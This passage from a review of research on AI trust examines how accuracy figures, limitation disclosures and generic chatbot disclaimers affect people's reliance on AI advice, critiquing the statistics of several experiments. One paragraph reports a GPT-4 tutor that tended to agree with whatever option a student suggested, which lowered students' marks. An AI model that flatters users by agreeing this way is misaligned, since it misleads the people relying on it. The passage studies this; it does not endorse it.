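Experience therefore corrects a misleading figure only under conditions that are often missing in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't know, and that the results of following advice may come late, have several possible causes or never become clear. In the first half of the speed-dating experiment, participants worked through 20 cases without feedback, and those who had read a high figure followed the model more, although its advice was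 no better than what the others saw. No group in these experiments went without feedback for longer than a single session, so it is unknown how long a wrong figure keeps influencing people.

### When a figure can help

Randomized experiments give good evidence that people rely more on an AI when its stated accuracy is high, and that feedback on its real performance changes their reliance further. The recommendations for writing a better accuracy figure have less evidence behind them.

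A user can act on "75% accurate" only if she has some idea how often she is right herself. Yin and colleagues recommend having people make some predictions alone before they use a model, so that they can see how accurate they are. The loan study suggests this might help, since its participants did badly and had no score from which to learn that. But none of these experiments compared people who saw their own score with people who saw only the AI's. A score from easy practice cases could also make people overconfident on hard ones.

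**A breakdown by kind of case.** The archivist needed separate figures for typed and handwritten documents. Experimenters have tested such breakdowns as behavior descriptions, with the mixed results reported above. Yin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a less demanding alternative. Developers would summarize the data they used to train and test the model, and users could judge from the summary whether the stated accuracy is likely to hold for them. To use such a summary, the archivist would have to notice that most of the test documents were typed and work out what that meant for her collection.

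For the insurance employee, "about one flag in three turns out to be fraud" is far more useful than "90% accurate", because it applies to the decision in front of her. Users may also care more about one type of error than the other, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. Yin and colleagues cite survey research by Kay and colleagues (2015), in which people judging whether a classifier was good enough gave more weight to the share of real cases it caught than to the share of its alarms that were right, though the balance varied with the application. None of the experiments in this section tested whether people make better decisions when they read a separate rate for each output, and such a rate would need updating whenever the mix of cases changed.

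## Limitation disclosures given before use

People can learn from an accuracy figure how often an AI errs, but not what its weaknesses are. Developers can describe those weaknesses in a limitation disclosure, such as a tutorial, help page or introductory screen that people read before their first decision with the system. The air traffic controllers' briefing about Free Flight and the slides about the two rerouting algorithms were both limitation disclosures. Both named the situations in which a tool was weak, but a disclosure can be much vaguer.

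A disclosure can do three things. Suppose that a program transcribes recorded interviews:

- It can lower expectations, for example by stating that about one word in ten will be wrong.
- It can explain why errors happen, for example because the developers trained the program mostly on studio recordings.
- It can help people recognize errors, for example by warning that the program drops words when two people speak at once.

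Lower expectations make people doubt the whole transcript more, while the warning about overlapping speech helps them choose which passages to check. The effect of an explanation depends more on the reader. One may infer that a recording from a noisy café will be transcribed badly, while another may only find the errors easier to forgive.

### Lower expectations and higher acceptance

Marketing researchers have found that customers are dissatisfied when a product falls short of what they expected. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, applied this idea to an email assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to a calendar. In a pretest, people expected the assistant to be about 75% accurate. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so it would disappoint most users.

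The researchers designed three ways to prepare people for this. The first was a gauge showing the 50% figure. The second was a table of four example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, including an apparent mistake. The third was a slider that let people choose between more missed requests and more false alarms.

In a first experiment, with 116 people after exclusions, those who saw the gauge rated how well the assistant worked at 6.8 out of 10, compared with 7.9 among those who didn't. The gauge lowered expectations, but people who had just read the correct figure still expected much more than 50%. People who saw the examples felt they understood the assistant better (5.9 out of 7, against 5.4), but the researchers didn't test whether they could predict its mistakes.

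In a second experiment, 325 people each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right on ten emails. One missed eight requests and raised two false alarms, and the other missed two and raised eight. Afterwards, participants answered five questions about acceptance, such as whether they would use the assistant and whether it was annoying.

Preparation helped only with the version that missed more requests. After use, acceptance of that version averaged 5.23 out of 7 among people who had seen one of the three designs and 4.56 among people who had seen none. Acceptance had fallen in both groups from its level before use (5.52 and 5.38), but it fell less among people who had seen a design. Preparation made no significant difference with the version that produced more false highlights. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this version barely disappointed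 people because they could ignore a false highlight, whereas they had to find a missed request and schedule the meeting by hand.

When the researchers compared each design with no preparation, only the slider significantly affected acceptance. The gauge had a weaker effect (p < 0.1), and the examples had no detectable effect. Each group had only about 20 people, so the ranking is uncertain. The slider's labels mentioned both kinds of error, but the slider also made people feel more in control, which a written disclosure doesn't do.

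Preparing people made no significant difference to how accurately or quickly they handled the emails. That isn't surprising, since anyone can catch the assistant's mistake by reading the email and seeing whether it asks for a meeting. People spent an average of 15 seconds on the designs, so a very short disclosure can change how satisfied people are, but the experiment provides no evidence that it also changes which outputs they follow.

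### A disclosure about skin-lesion predictions

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a disclosure brings people's trust in an AI closer to its real performance. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The study's 418 participants, recruited in the United Kingdom in October 2025, were balanced by sex, age and region. Each judged 15 predictions by a real AI model built to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs.

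With each photograph, participants saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a reliability score, which showed how closely the image resembled the model's training data. They also saw a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. The trust and trustworthiness ratings were almost identical, so the researchers combined them.

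All participants read a long introduction to medical AI and to the scores on the screen. One part of the introduction came in five versions. The version with the limitation notice showed participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

| Version of the introduction | Average trust in the predictions |
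| --- | --- |
| No examples | 66.8 |
| Two predictions the AI was confident about | 69.8 |
| Two predictions the AI was unconfident about | 71.3 |
| One prediction of each kind | 71.2 |
| One of each kind, plus the limitation notice | 73.1 |

The people who had read about this weakness trusted the predictions most. They appeared to have understood the notice, averaging 3.99 out of 5 on two check questions, compared with 3.40 for the other groups. Their trust was 6.3 points higher than that of people who saw no examples, about half the typical spread among individuals. The difference was still 5.7 points after the researchers adjusted for personal differences such as a general tendency to trust AI (p = 0.027). Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were also 5.6 points higher (p = 0.013). A 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no significant difference after the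 same adjustments.

The limitation group saw two examples as well as the notice, while the lowest-scoring group saw neither, so the notice can't be credited with the whole difference in trust between them. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example without the notice, and they trusted the predictions only 1.9 points less than the limitation group (p = 0.42). The examples, or just the amount of information, may account for most of the difference.

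### Whether the disclosure improved calibration

Higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. Ventura and colleagues therefore measured calibration, or how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks of the AI's performance, including its accuracy on the cases that person saw and the share of melanomas it caught in those cases. They conclude that the limitation notice was the only part of the introductions that reliably affected calibration, and only when they calculated it from the ratings of individual cases.

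The limitation group and people who saw no examples differed significantly in how far their trust ratings were from three of the six benchmarks, and in how far their accuracy estimates were from four. Ventura and colleagues don't state in the main text which group was closer, so the result is evidence that the introduction affected calibration, but not that it improved it. In all five groups, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the AI's accuracy on the cases people saw, so the average had no obvious error for a disclosure to correct.

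The set of 15 cases that people received explained about 31% of the variation in calibration for trust and 33% for accuracy estimates, while the introductions added about 3% each. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, and that using an AI shapes people's judgments more than what they read beforehand does.

Much of that gap could come from how they measured calibration. Suppose everyone rated every prediction at 70, and the AI was right on 60% of one set of cases and 75% of another. Ratings would be 10 points too high for the first set and 5 points too low for the second. The set of cases would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference in the AI's accuracy.

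The ratings themselves give a fairer comparison. The set of cases people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust, and the introductions they read explained nearly as much, another 5.4%.

Only the researchers had the diagnoses, so participants also never learned which predictions were right and could respond only to the scores on the screen. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This fits the earlier finding that students without feedback followed a chatbot that was always wrong as often as one that was always right.

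Participants in the experiment only gave ratings and did not have to diagnose a lesion or decide whether to follow or override the AI. An average rating over 15 cases can't show whether people trusted the correct predictions more than the wrong ones.

This disclosure would have been hard to use anyway, because someone looking at a single photograph can't see whether a slight rotation would change the AI's answer. But a phone app user could photograph the same mole several times and compare the scores. A disclosure that recommended this would give users a way to recognize unstable predictions, but the experiment didn't test one.

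### Explaining why a system errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments that measured both trust and reliance. Students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first, they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

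One possible reason, which Cabrera and colleagues suggested for behavior descriptions, is that an AI seems less dependable overall when its errors are unexplained. But an explanation can restore trust without helping people spot later errors.

An explanation of how a system works can also make people more careful. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes long, about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group watched no video.

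In August 2025, 604 people in the United States went through this procedure and answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each. Each question came with a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of the responses were correct. Half also contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. The researchers counted participants as relying on Theta when their answer matched Theta's.

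People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on responses that contradicted themselves. This change in behavior was more selective than a general loss of confidence in the system. None of the videos was designed as a limitation disclosure, but the machine video explained where the output comes from, as a disclosure can. That explanation may have reminded viewers that a fluent answer isn't necessarily carefully considered.

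The extra caution could hardly have improved their answers in this experiment. Theta's self-contradictory responses were correct as often as its consistent ones, and the researchers had chosen questions they didn't expect people to be able to answer alone. A participant who didn't know the answer would be right half the time whether she accepted or rejected a self-contradictory response. In ordinary use, a contradiction may be a better sign of error, and a user who notices one can look for another source.

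Chen and colleagues had shown the same videos to 470 other people nine months earlier and asked for their opinions. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7) and were more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. Although the two experiments involved different people, they suggest that the same message can improve attitudes toward AI and reduce reliance on some of its answers.

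### When more reliance is justified

Dzindolet and colleagues give the most direct evidence that admitting weakness can raise reliance. The higher trust in the skin-lesion study and the higher acceptance of the email assistant also support this, but more weakly, because neither trust nor acceptance is a measure of reliance.

Whether the rise is a fault depends on how good the system is compared with the person using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student looking for camouflaged soldiers is right on 70% of slides by herself and that she and the aid make their mistakes independently. Before reading an explanation, she follows the aid in half of their disagreements. Afterwards, she follows it in 70% of them:

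| Right answers on 100 slides | Aid that is 90% accurate | Aid that is 60% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the explanation | 80 | 65 |
| After the explanation | 84 | 63 |

Her extra reliance corrects an unjustified distrust if she has the better aid, but the same explanation makes her decisions worse if she has the worse one. She can't tell from the explanation which aid she has, because a reason for errors doesn't indicate how common they are. Giving an accuracy figure along with the reason therefore makes sense.

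There is little evidence on how such a combination works. Kocielnik and colleagues showed some people both the 50% figure and the examples, but they excluded everyone who saw a combination of designs from their analysis of acceptance, because these people had differed in acceptance before they saw anything.

The example treats all slides alike. Total reliance is a poor test of a disclosure that names a real failure condition, because people should rely on the AI less where the condition applies and may be right to rely on it more elsewhere. The informed group in the rerouting experiment came closest to this pattern.

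Developers have a commercial reason to welcome higher acceptance even if people get no better at spotting errors. Kocielnik and colleagues present their designs as ways to keep users satisfied with an imperfect product, and the designs did this for one version of an assistant that was wrong half the time. Higher acceptance does little harm with an email tool whose mistakes are easy to see. It would be concerning if the same text made people comfortable with a medical app whose errors they couldn't see.

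Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that drivers' trust in an automated car fell temporarily when the car malfunctioned or they had to take over control, and recovered as the car drove without errors. Giving drivers transparent information before the first drive prevented the drop, and the researchers recommend that tutorials cover a system's possible limitations.

The driver's trust can reasonably stay steady after a failure she had read about, because she has learned nothing new about the car. Her trust ought to fall if the tutorial left out that kind of failure, at least until she knows how often it happens. A disclosure that prevented the drop in both cases would leave her less watchful when she had good reason to be careful.

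## Generic disclaimers on chatbot output

Unlike a limitation disclosure, a generic disclaimer appears with the output, so people can see it while they decide whether to accept an answer. But the same disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers. Trials that compared AI output with and without a disclaimer have found anything from no effect to a modest improvement. Most of the improvements were on tasks where people could find the AI's errors themselves.

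Blanchard and colleagues describe a sequence from skepticism through verification to reliance, and a disclaimer can fail at any step. A user may overlook the disclaimer, already know that chatbots make mistakes, or want to check the output but have no way to do so. Three of the 18 studies in their review tested a general disclaimer. They classify all three as studies of reliance alone, which makes it hard to tell at which step a disclaimer failed.

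### Changing an answer after advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning that ChatGPT has displayed: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case histories, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an argument for the other, presented as ChatGPT's, and could change their answer. A random half saw the warning prominently displayed with the argument.

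Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The paper's title states that such warnings fail, but the trial's results are less conclusive. Starting from 15.3%, the confidence interval covers rates from about 8% to about 32%, so the warning could have halved or doubled the number of changes.

The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so changing an answer was neither right nor wrong. The trial therefore measured how much students relied on the AI, but not whether they did so appropriately. The ambiguity also made the advice to check hard to follow, because a student who reread the case would find support for both diagnoses.

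Students also kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time even without the warning, so the warning could not have reduced their reliance on the AI by much. Kıyak and colleagues report an average weight of advice of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking, and conclude that ChatGPT's credibility was already near its minimum. But with only two diagnoses, a student either adopts the advice completely or not at all, so the 0.15 is the share of answers that changed. That share could also be low because some students had found good evidence for their diagnosis in the case and kept it for that reason, whatever they thought of ChatGPT.

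The warning may have prompted some students to argue with ChatGPT's advice without changing how often they took it. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

Bo and colleagues gave 400 online workers tasks with right answers. Each worker answered two logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often. For one group, each piece of advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and a remark that the AI might not know the whole context.

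For the jars, the table counts people as following advice only if they adopted it almost completely.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic questions: followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 0.2 |
| Logic questions: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 0.05 |
| Logic questions: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 0.04 |
| Jars: followed good advice | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |
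| Jars: followed bad advice | 32% | 21% | 0.02 |
| Jars: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 0.2 |

On the logic questions, people shown the disclaimer followed bad advice less often and good advice at least as often. Their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) rose from about 0.26 to about 0.70, while their overall willingness to follow the AI hardly changed. On the jar task, they followed both kinds of advice less often, though the drop for good advice could be due to chance. Under looser definitions of following advice, the disclaimer made even less difference to the jar ratio, which rose from 1.07 to 1.17 under one definition and from 1.32 to 1.38 under another.

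The improvement on the logic questions is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every piece of advice. People must have examined the advice better. They can do that with a logic question, which contains everything needed to test an answer, but they can't count the hidden beans in a photograph. The timing data don't support this explanation, though. Of the three interventions, the disclaimer had the smallest effect on how long people spent on the advice.

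People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. This is consistent with the better ratio on the logic questions, because people's first answers to those questions were right only 36% of the time, so those who rejected wrong advice usually kept a wrong answer of their own. If the rates in the table are correct, the disclaimer would have raised final accuracy on these questions by only about 4 percentage points, too little to detect reliably with 200 answers per group.

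The p-value of 0.04 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one of many tests. Besides the disclaimer, Bo and colleagues tested highlighting on uncertain words and advice that implied its answer without stating it. They compared each of the three interventions with plain advice on three measures, once for the logic questions and three times for the jars. That makes 36 comparisons, 12 of them for the disclaimer, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Even if none of the interventions worked, about two of the 36 would be significant by chance. Two of the disclaimer's 12 comparisons were significant, but neither would remain so after a correction for 12 tests. The logic result would not remain significant even after a correction for just the three interventions.

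In the disclaimer's favor, the researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance, and the ratio rose in all four comparisons, although three of these used the same jar answers. The logic result also depends on only two questions. Bo and colleagues conclude that a fixed disclaimer can work better than the more specialized methods, but the ratio for advice that only implied its answer was 1.54, and they report no test of whether the disclaimer's 1.62 is really higher.

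### When the AI is often wrong

In another trial, described in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave students in a university database course an AI tutor built on GPT-4. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 talked to the tutor. The first question had five options and could have more than one right answer. Students answered it alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

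Students who used the tutor on this question lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 between their first and revised answers, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers partly blamed the tutor's tendency to agree with whatever a student suggested, so that a student who asked whether option C was correct might well be told that it was.

About half of the students had a tutor that ended its replies with a reminder to verify the information. These students lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = 0.06). In the abstract, Bo, Kumar and colleagues write that disclaimers "may" reduce over-reliance on incorrect advice, which is a fair reading of this result. Later, they go further than the evidence supports by stating that disclaimers improved students' performance and recommending that designers use them.

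The number of options that students changed is a more direct measure of the tutor's influence. It averaged 1.04 with the disclaimer and 1.26 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Ratings of the tutor's helpfulness and trustworthiness did not differ significantly either. The clearest difference was in the students' messages to the tutor, which averaged 26 words with the disclaimer and 22 without (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that the disclaimer led students to explain their thinking more fully, but they did not test this.

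Even if the smaller loss of marks is real, the disclaimer text may not have caused it. The researchers created the reminders by instructing the model to mention its limitations and ask students to be careful. That instruction could also have made the rest of the tutor's replies more tentative. The experiment with logic questions avoided this problem because the researchers added a fixed sentence to advice they had already generated.

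The disclaimer may have made little impression on students. Nobody mentioned it in their comments, although many complained about the tutor's mistakes. Several wanted citations or references to the course material so that they could check answers more easily. Others did not want to check answers at all, and one asked for a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes. The students already had doubts about chatbots before the experiment, when they rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7.

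Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found a clearer benefit with an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An earlier study had found that people do this task well unaided. For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI gave recommendations that were systematically wrong in one direction, for example by calling certain diseased samples healthy. The participants then classified 25 more pictures alone, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

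In one experiment, 100 participants read a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased, and 98 did not. The warned participants were less likely to carry the AI's bias into their own later decisions. Another experiment added a group that worked without AI throughout. The warning again gave some protection, but warned participants who had the AI's help still made more errors than this group.

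A disclaimer could help people more easily in these two trials than it could with a good AI. The tutor lowered students' marks on average, and the biased AI led people into errors they would have avoided alone. Anything that made people follow such an AI less would have helped them, even if they got no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The tissue trial still shows that one general message can influence people's decisions over dozens of cases, at least when they can tell the right answer by looking.

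### Belief in what a chatbot writes

Chatbot users often have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning on 419 people in this situation. Each participant read 18 questions with answers written by ChatGPT. Six were true, six contained a small fabrication and six a large one. For one question, the correct answer gave a color as white, the small fabrication changed it to pale violet, and the large one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies were keeping the matter secret.

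Half of the participants saw a line with every answer, based on one that ChatGPT used in 2023: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." They rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5:

| | No warning | Warning | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| Small fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 | 0.03 |
| Large fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 | 0.002 |

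The warning slightly lowered belief in the false answers and left belief in the true ones unchanged. Participants rated 25% of the small fabrications as inaccurate without the warning and 32% with it. For the large fabrications, the figures were 48% and 57%. The warning helped more with the large fabrications, which were easier to notice.

Two features of the experiment probably made the warning more useful than it would be in daily life. Two-thirds of the answers contained false information, far more than a user would normally see. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which gave them a reason to look for errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quick fact may never consider whether the reply is true.

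Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The warning increased dislikes of false answers but did not reduce likes or shares. Participants shared only 11% to 15% of each kind of answer, so there was little sharing to reduce. But they liked 34% of the large fabrications, and the warning did not significantly change that rate. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people like and share answers for reasons other than accuracy, such as topic or tone. This also matters to developers, who can use such ratings to train their models.

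A disclaimer had no effect when the text was a political argument instead of a factual answer. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Participants read the article and then rated their agreement with claims such as that one. After the article, some of them saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, the same two sentences that the medical students saw.

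People who had read the article agreed with the claims more than people who had read an unrelated text, and the disclaimer did not change this (p = 0.64). The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one. This is better evidence of no effect than the trial with medical students provides. The disclaimer did not significantly change people's general trust in AI-generated information either (p = 0.11), but here the Bayes factor was only 1.6, which is inconclusive.

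Trust did fall among people who, before the article, read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems learn from biased human data and sometimes make things up. These people became more skeptical of AI in general, but the article influenced them as much as it influenced the others. Blanchard and colleagues cite this result in a discussion of disclaimers. It illustrates skepticism without a change in reliance, but the skepticism came from the long passage, not the short disclaimer.

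In a second experiment, with 620 people, some participants read a correction after the article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarized the main criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced the article's influence (p = 0.008). A longer version of the passage about AI's faults did not do so on its own (p = 0.07), although the difference between the two effects was not significant. People who read both were no more likely to agree with the claims than people who had never seen the misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues think that readers who had only learned to distrust AI did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article.

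In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues likewise found no effect on a subject that few readers know well. They showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, sometimes with a disclaimer about the uncertain quality of the chatbot's data. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. The study did not measure whether people would act on the information.

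### Whether people check

Many disclaimers include a request to check the answer, so the most direct test is whether people check it, which few trials have measured. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over two screenshots of a chatbot conversation, one about a travel or service question and one about poor sleep. Half of the participants saw a note under the answer warning that it might be incomplete or unsuitable for their circumstances and recommending that they check authoritative sources or consult a professional. They also saw labels there naming unspecified sources.

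People who saw the additions were more inclined to check the information than those who didn't (4.72 and 4.41 on a seven-point scale, p < 0.001), but about as willing to follow the advice (4.97 and 5.03, p = 0.13). After each screenshot, participants could open a panel with information about sources. Of those who saw the additions, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others, but this gap was not quite significant after adjustment for differences between the participants (p = 0.07).

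The effect on intentions may be partly due to timing, since people had just read a recommendation to check when the researchers asked whether they would. Opening a panel is also a very weak form of checking. The note and the source labels always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them made the difference. Yu and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a warning can affect earlier steps, such as the intention to check, without changing people's decisions.

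A less controlled study found no consistent effect even on intentions. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 invented conversations with a medical chatbot, seven of which included a disclaimer. Disclaimers were associated with a greater wish for a second opinion in some conversations but not in others. The conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, and the disclaimers differed in wording, so the study can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. Its more useful result is that, depending on the conversation, between 11% and 36% of participants thought inaccurate medical advice was accurate, which would give them little reason to check it.

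Explicitly telling people to check AI advice does not guarantee better decisions. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments comparing people told to stay skeptical and check each piece of AI advice with people given only information about the AI. The instruction improved people's ability to tell right from wrong in one experiment and had no effect in another. In the other two, the instructed group tended to do slightly worse. People may have forgotten the instruction because it appeared only at the start, but it was also much more forceful than the disclaimer under a chat window.

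Outside the laboratory, Blanchard and colleagues point to a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Several courts have penalized lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented. The reviewers take this as a sign that general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or laborious. The cases do show that many people who should have checked did not. But nobody has counted the invented citations that people caught before filing, so we can't tell from the database how much the warnings helped.

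### Why the results differ

The trials that compared a disclaimer with none differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | Wording | Could people find errors from what they saw? | Result with the disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Can make mistakes, check | No, the cases fit both answers | No clear change |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Remember to verify | Yes, with effort | Better choice of advice (p = 0.04) |
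| Bo and colleagues, jars | Remember to verify | Hardly | No better choice of advice |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | Remember to verify, in varying words | Partly, if they knew the course material | Fewer marks lost (p = 0.06) |
| Nahar and colleagues | May be inaccurate | Often, from general knowledge | Less belief in false answers only |
| Vicente and Matute | May contain errors and biases | Yes, by looking | Less copying of the AI's bias |
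| Spearing and colleagues | Can make mistakes, check | Not without knowing economics | No change |
| Greussing and colleagues | Uncertain training data | Probably not | No change |

Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. In the logic task, the disclaimer reduced the rate at which people followed bad advice from 56% to 44%. This is an odds ratio of about 0.62, which is within the interval of 0.46 to 2.59 from the trial with medical students. Disclaimers could therefore have had the same modest effect in both trials, even though only one detected it.

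The wording of a disclaimer can't by itself explain these results. The ChatGPT line that failed twice includes a request to check, while the warning that lowered belief in fabricated answers only stated that AI can make mistakes. The instruction to check every piece of advice helped in only one of four experiments. The wording may still matter, since none of these trials compared a request to verify with a statement of fallibility on the same task. Most respondents to a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) already knew that AI can err. Telling such people so adds little, whereas a request to verify gives them something to do.

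The task explains more, since disclaimers tended to help when people could find the error in the material in front of them, by rereading a logic question, comparing cells or noticing an absurd claim. They did not help when people had no way to judge the answer. Similarly, behavior descriptions helped with the woodpeckers but not with the fake reviews. One weakness of this explanation is that it came after the results. A proper test would show people the same disclaimer on two sets of questions that differ only in how easy the answers are to check.

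The choice of measure also affects whether a study can detect an effect. A slight increase in doubt can show up in a five-point accuracy rating, but a student who is slightly less sure of ChatGPT's diagnosis may still make the same choice. In the speed-dating task, high confidence scores changed people's beliefs but not their choices. However, the trials on economics and sunscreen also used rating scales and found no effect.

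The results of the experiment with logic questions don't clearly show that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior, although Blanchard and colleagues describe it as the most direct evidence for that claim. People who saw the disclaimer rated the advice as less helpful but not significantly less accurate, and the disclaimer may also have changed which advice they followed.

A disclaimer's effect also depends on how much people rely on the AI to begin with. The medical students rejected the AI's advice about 85% of the time without any warning, while the online workers followed more than half of the bad advice on the logic questions. There was far more over-reliance to reduce among the workers. Even participants who weren't shown a disclaimer had probably seen ChatGPT's standing warning many times if they used it, so the trials measured the effect of adding one more reminder, not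 of removing the warnings altogether.

The mix of right and wrong advice in these trials also makes disclaimers that mainly increase people's reluctance to follow advice look more useful than they would if less of the advice were wrong. In the jar task, the observed rate of near-complete adoption fell by 11 percentage points for bad advice and 8 points for good advice, which is a slight gain when half of the advice is bad. If only 20 of every 100 pieces of advice were bad, the same drops would mean that people almost completely adopted about 2 fewer bad pieces and 6 fewer good ones.

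## Wording, placement and repetition of warnings

The trials of generic disclaimers mostly compared a warning with no warning. A company that has decided to warn users still has to choose the warning's wording, placement and frequency. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarizes research on warnings, which describes people noticing a warning, understanding it and then responding. With chatbots, it helps to divide the response into believing the warning and acting on it. A user may notice and understand the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" but not believe that it applies to the answer in front of her, or she may believe that it does and still not check the answer.

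### Placement

Todkar tested placement in a survey of 52 people, who rated short paragraphs of advice about money, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Respondents then rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for small type. Placement had no statistically significant effect.

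This is weak evidence that placement doesn't matter. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question was evidently a poor measure of the disclaimers' effect. Most respondents were also highly educated, and the survey did not ask them to make decisions.

A developer can also put the warning inside the chatbot's reply, where the user is already reading. Bo, Kumar and colleagues did this with their database tutor, but no group saw the same reminder outside the replies, so the experiment can't show whether this placement was better.

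### Repetition

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something people encounter repeatedly without consequence. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. In the same way, people who have seen many similar warnings stop noticing the text, so the warnings lose their effect at the first step.

People can also notice a warning and have good reason to ignore it. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and shows the same warning under all 100. A user who checks every answer will find nothing wrong 95 times. If the warning appeared under only 20 answers, including 4 of the wrong ones, one in five of the answers with warnings would be wrong, and she would have more reason to keep checking them. But she might miss the fifth error, which would have no warning.

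Todkar suggests that the survey shows signs of "banner blindness", because respondents gave the banner a low influence rating on the paragraphs about AI. But each respondent took the survey only once, so the survey can't show that anyone's attention had declined. None of the disclaimer trials in the previous section followed people through weeks of ordinary use either. A better test would give new users a chatbot with or without the standing warning for several months and compare how many errors each group caught at the beginning and end.

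### What people want a warning to say

Most Americans already know that generative AI can make mistakes, as generic disclaimers warn. Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of these, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely, and 2% said never. People who used AI were about as likely as non-users to think it errs often. The fifth of respondents who thought errors were rare or nonexistent might still learn something from a reminder that AI can err.

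Respondents also read sample statements and marked the words they liked or found helpful and those they disliked or found unhelpful. "AI can make mistakes" received about 1.5 positive marks for every negative one, compared with about four for "Verify the results". Kelley and colleagues recommend avoiding vague, repeated warnings and giving people clear advice on checking results.

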